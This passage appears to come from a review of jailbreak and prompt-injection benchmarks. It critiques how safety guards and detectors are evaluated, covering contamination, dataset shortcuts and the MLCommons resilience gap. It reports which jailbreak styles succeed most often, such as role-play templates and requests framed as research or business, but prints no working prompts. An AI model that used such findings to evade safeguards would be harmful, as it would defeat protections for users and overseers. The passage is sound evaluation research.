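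The two groups of prompts are hard to compare because they seem to contain very different shares of harmless prompts. The paper's totals imply that about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. Young describes the public group as coming from JailbreakBench (a standard test set), the jackhhao set and the forum jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected, but those three sources supplied at most 900 prompts. The rest must be ordinary harmless conversations from a fourth source.

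Accuracy counts a guard as correct when it lets a harmless prompt through. A guard that blocked nothing would therefore score about 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. This gap of more than 30 points would appear even without contamination.

The published totals are enough to estimate each guard's gap on harmful prompts alone. The estimates are ranges because the paper doesn't give each guard's score on the ten harmless new prompts.

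| Guard | Reported gap (points) | Estimated gap on harmful prompts alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 39 to 48 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |

Qwen3Guard's large drop is still there after this correction, but LlamaGuard-3-8B's disappears. LlamaGuard blocked only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either group, and its public score looked better because it let through nearly all the harmless ones.

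A small gap isn't necessarily a good sign either, since a guard that guessed at random would have no gap. Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice where new attacks are likely, but it correctly classified only about half of the harmful prompts and two thirds of the harmless ones. In 11.1% of cases, it also answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

The new prompts were probably harder, which may explain Qwen3Guard's drop. About half of them present the request as research or business. In one example, a supposed supplier asks how to access a company's vendor database, whereas the public example beside it openly asks for malicious software. A real supplier might ask the same question, so a guard that lets it through isn't obviously wrong. However, the people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely on which ones a guard should block. Young, who wrote the new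 prompts, acknowledges that they may favour attack styles that seemed likely to succeed.

Differences in difficulty also fit the errors on the public prompts better than contamination does. Across all the guards, the error rate was 9% to 28% on the JailbreakBench categories, 57% on the forum jailbreaks and 77% to 97% on the main categories of new prompts. The forum jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023, before JailbreakBench came out, so guards had at least as much chance to train on them as on JailbreakBench. If exposure mattered most, the forum jailbreaks should have been among the easiest prompts. Instead, the guards did best on openly harmful requests. Some forum templates contain little harmful content until someone adds a request, which could also have raised the error rate.

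### A detector that fell from perfect to zero

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report an even larger fall. Protect AI's detector got a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on 50 prompts they had generated with a language model, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. They interpret this as evidence that the detector had memorised public attacks.

F1 combines two measures. Precision, $P$, is the share of flagged prompts that are actually malicious, and recall, $R$, is the share of malicious prompts that the detector flags:

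$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The score is 1 if the detector flags every malicious prompt and nothing else, and 0 if it doesn't catch any.

The two sets of prompts test different abilities. The 50 prompts included jailbreaks and prompt injections. The JailbreakBench set has 100 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, and the harmful ones are plain requests without jailbreaks. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), which used the same set, gives a request about tampering with voting machines as an example. Protect AI says its product detects prompt injections but "does not detect jailbreak attacks". A plain request about voting machines is neither a prompt injection nor a jailbreak, so the detector could miss it and still work as intended.

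The zero can't be right in any case. Neves and colleagues say they tried different thresholds for flagging a prompt and reported each detector's best F1. A detector with a low enough threshold flags all 200 prompts, which gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 0.667, so no detector's best score can be lower than that. GuardNet, the researchers' own detector, scored 0.714, only slightly better than flagging everything, and it wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless prompts.

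The paper also gives each detector's AUROC, the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Protect AI's detector scored 0.600 on plain harmful requests, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. That doesn't show that it had memorised the other prompts.

The JailbreakBench prompts may not have been new to the detectors either, although Neves and colleagues assume they were. According to *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), 45% of them come from older public collections. Neves and colleagues acknowledge that the model that wrote their 50 prompts may have reproduced known attacks, but they don't show that any of the 50 were in Protect AI's training data.

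### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

A detector can get an inflated score even if it never trained on the test prompts. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 public datasets totaling about 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts, and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations. In the usual test, a classifier trains on some prompts from every dataset and is scored on the rest. One classifier reached an AUROC of 0.996 on this test.

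Fomin then left one dataset out of training at a time and tested the classifier on it. The AUROC fell to 0.912. The classifier ranked a malicious prompt below a harmless one 8.8% of the time on these unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.4% in the usual test.

Classifiers could label many prompts correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from, because six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. One of the harmless datasets was a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, so a classifier that recognised an Enron email could label it harmless without looking for an attack. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Several standard methods for making classifiers rely less on such shortcuts didn't close the gap.

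A detector often doesn't need to process a prompt's meaning to classify it. In a check that accompanies *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained a classifier only on how often words and pairs of adjacent words appeared in each example. Of the 26 public safety datasets they examined, 14 were suitable for this test. The AUROC was at least 0.70 on all 14 and reached 1.00 on the easiest. Wu and Wei kept related examples together, such as those built from the same template, so the classifier couldn't do well by memorising a template.

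This is an alternative explanation for Young's results. If guards learn which words usually appear in harmful prompts, they will do well on public requests that use those words and badly on new ones that avoid them, even if neither set was in their training data. Some of those words are legitimate clues, since a request for help with a bomb will probably mention a bomb. But a high score on such a dataset is weak evidence that a guard can recognise a harmful request in unfamiliar language.

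Wu and Wei built their own datasets from minimal pairs, which are pairs of examples that differ only in the part that decides the label. In one pair, the user wants to print realistic banknotes in the first version and stage money in the second. For their jailbreak dataset, they put both versions inside the same wrapper. The wrappers include 257 public jailbreak templates, many from Shen and colleagues' collection. A detector that reacts only to the template would score both versions the same and do no better than chance.

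Even with this design, giveaway words were hard to avoid. Claude wrote the pairs while a program tracked words that kept appearing in only the harmful or only the harmless version. At the end, there were more than 500,000 pairs, and "never" appeared only in the harmful version 13,896 more times than only in the harmless one, counting each pair once. Further editing cut the difference to 7,377.

### The MLCommons benchmark

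*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) also compares each prompt with a matching version of itself. MLCommons is a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The researchers sent 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, to eight open-weight models, then rewrote the requests using known jailbreak techniques and sent them again. The "resilience gap" is the percentage of safe answers to the plain requests minus the percentage for the rewritten ones. Because the underlying request stays the same, differences in subject matter can't create a gap as they could in Young's study.

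The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, an average gap of 7.57 points. The gap varied greatly between kinds of harm:

| Category | Unsafe answers, plain request | Unsafe answers, jailbreak | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
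| All 11 categories | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The models refused plain requests about violence and weapons most reliably, so jailbreaks had the most room to increase unsafe responses in those categories. A test that used only plain requests would have made those categories look the safest, but with jailbreaks they were about as unsafe as the rest.

Role-play and template attacks, the broad type that includes DAN, got unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, more often than any other type. Encodings, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes to the text succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, slightly more often than plain requests.

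The starting requests came from a public practice set, so some of the models may have trained on them. If a model had learned to refuse the plain requests but not their jailbreak versions, the gap between its results on the two would be exaggerated. MLCommons plans to draw future requests from a private set.

### Models that did better under attack

The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies the average for the five larger ones was close to zero. Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had a positive gap of 3.3 points.

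Maple and colleagues offer several possible reasons and say that their results can't distinguish between them. The models may not have understood some of the rewritten requests, or the judge may have failed to decode some of the answers. The models may also have recognised the jailbreaks and refused because of how the prompts looked. Maple and colleagues warn that developers may train models to do this, which could make a model reject a harmless request because it arrives in a jailbreak template.

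The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 is an extreme example. Its resilience gap on Shen and colleagues' popular jailbreaks would be about −31 points if every answer counted as unsafe, yet rewording made many of the same templates work again. A negative gap can therefore mean that a model reacts to familiar templates but may not recognise the same harmful request in an unfamiliar form.

Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores, because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". They think developers may be able to block prompts that look like jailbreaks without losing much usefulness. That would need testing, since people also use role-play for stories and games. Wu and Wei's pairs would suit such a test well, because a model that reacts to the template would refuse both versions, while one that responds to the request itself should refuse only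 the harmful version.

The judge's errors make small gaps harder to interpret. On answers that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because they would produce an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, and the reported rates were 11.08% and 18.65%. The labelled answers were all responses to jailbreaks and were presumably harder to judge than most. If the judge makes more mistakes on answers to jailbreaks than on answers to plain requests, those mistakes could account for part of the 7.57-point gap.

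### Secrecy and outside checking

MLCommons publishes an overall grade and resilience gap for each model, but it reports results by type of harm and type of attack only as averages across all eight models. It withholds the exact attacks, the rewritten prompts, and the models and instructions that make up the judge. Authorised auditors and researchers can see the detailed evidence under controlled conditions. By the time of publication, one MLCommons member organisation had reviewed how the attacks were implemented.

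This secrecy makes sense because developers could train on published prompts or tune their models to score well with a published judge, and attackers could reuse whatever worked. But it also limits which models MLCommons can test, because sending a prompt to a company's API gives the company a copy. That is one reason the first version covers only open-weight models. Its results provide little evidence about the closed commercial products that many people use.

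Even if the benchmark's prompts are kept secret, their techniques are also not new. Maple and colleagues took all of them from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a developer may have trained on the public originals. The benchmark can still fairly measure resistance to known types of jailbreak, as it is meant to, but a good score is weaker evidence of resistance to unpublished attacks.

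The main drawback is that outsiders have to trust MLCommons about errors they can't see. For example, the researchers used a small Qwen model to write the prompts for one attack and to help choose the settings for the attacks, then tested the same model, which may have made it look more vulnerable than it was. They noticed the overlap only after collecting the answers, kept the model in the results and disclosed the problem. Nobody could have discovered it from the scores alone. The researchers also include people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Microsoft, and two of the eight models came from Google, which is another reason to want independent auditors.

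A benchmark could let outsiders check more without publishing its prompts immediately. MLCommons could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test set, a short code that would change if anyone altered the prompts, and release the prompts once it had replaced them with new ones. Outsiders could then confirm that the test hadn't changed and rerun it on archived copies of the same open-weight models. This would suit less dangerous categories better than weapons, because a prompt that works on a downloadable model could keep working on copies people already have.

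### A test that would isolate contamination

To isolate the effect of contamination, researchers would need old and new prompts that differ only in whether the model could have trained on them. They could take several hundred jailbreaks published well before a model's training cutoff and, after the cutoff, write a matching prompt for each, with a similar template, length and harmful request but new wording. They would keep the new prompts private and turn off web search during the test. A defence tuned to the old prompts' style should help about equally with both sets, because the new prompts share that style.

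The safest choice is to test a fixed snapshot of the model and pair each public jailbreak with a prompt written after the snapshot's release. The company's announced training cutoff may be too early, because the company may keep adding jailbreaks in post-training long after it has finished collecting pretraining text. Any guard that the company updates without notice would also have to be switched off or frozen.

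The researchers would then need to check that the old and new prompts are equally difficult. One way is to run both on a reference model whose training ended before any of the prompts existed. If $O$ and $N$ are the attack success rates for old and new prompts, $T$ is the tested model and $R$ is the reference model, the estimated effect of contamination is

$$C=(N_T-O_T)-(N_R-O_R)$$

Suppose the old prompts work 40% of the time on the reference model and the new ones 42%, while on the tested model the old prompts work 5% of the time and the new ones 20%. The estimate is the 15-point gap on the tested model minus the 2-point gap on the reference model, or 13 points. With 400 prompts in each group and one attempt per prompt, the margin of error would be about 8 points, so a 13-point effect would probably be detectable. A negative estimate would suggest that exposure had made the old prompts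 more effective, perhaps because the training data included harmful answers to them.

People mostly published the old prompts because they worked, so the new prompts also need to be selected for working. The researchers could keep only pairs in which both prompts work on the same older model, which should not be the reference model.

*Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), an evaluation of a commercial detector, uses two checks that would help here. The first groups prompts that share roughly 80% or more of their five-character fragments, which would reveal any new prompt that is nearly a copy of an old one. The second is a classifier trained to tell training prompts from test prompts. If a similar classifier could easily tell old jailbreaks from new ones, the two sets would not be well matched.

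Researchers who control a model's training could avoid most of the matching. They could write a batch of new jailbreaks, add a randomly chosen half to the training data with refusals, and leave out the rest. Random selection would make the two halves about equally difficult on average, so a large difference between the model's scores on them after training would show how much contamination can raise a score. Researchers would still need the matched test to find out how much contamination has raised the score of a commercial model whose training data is secret.
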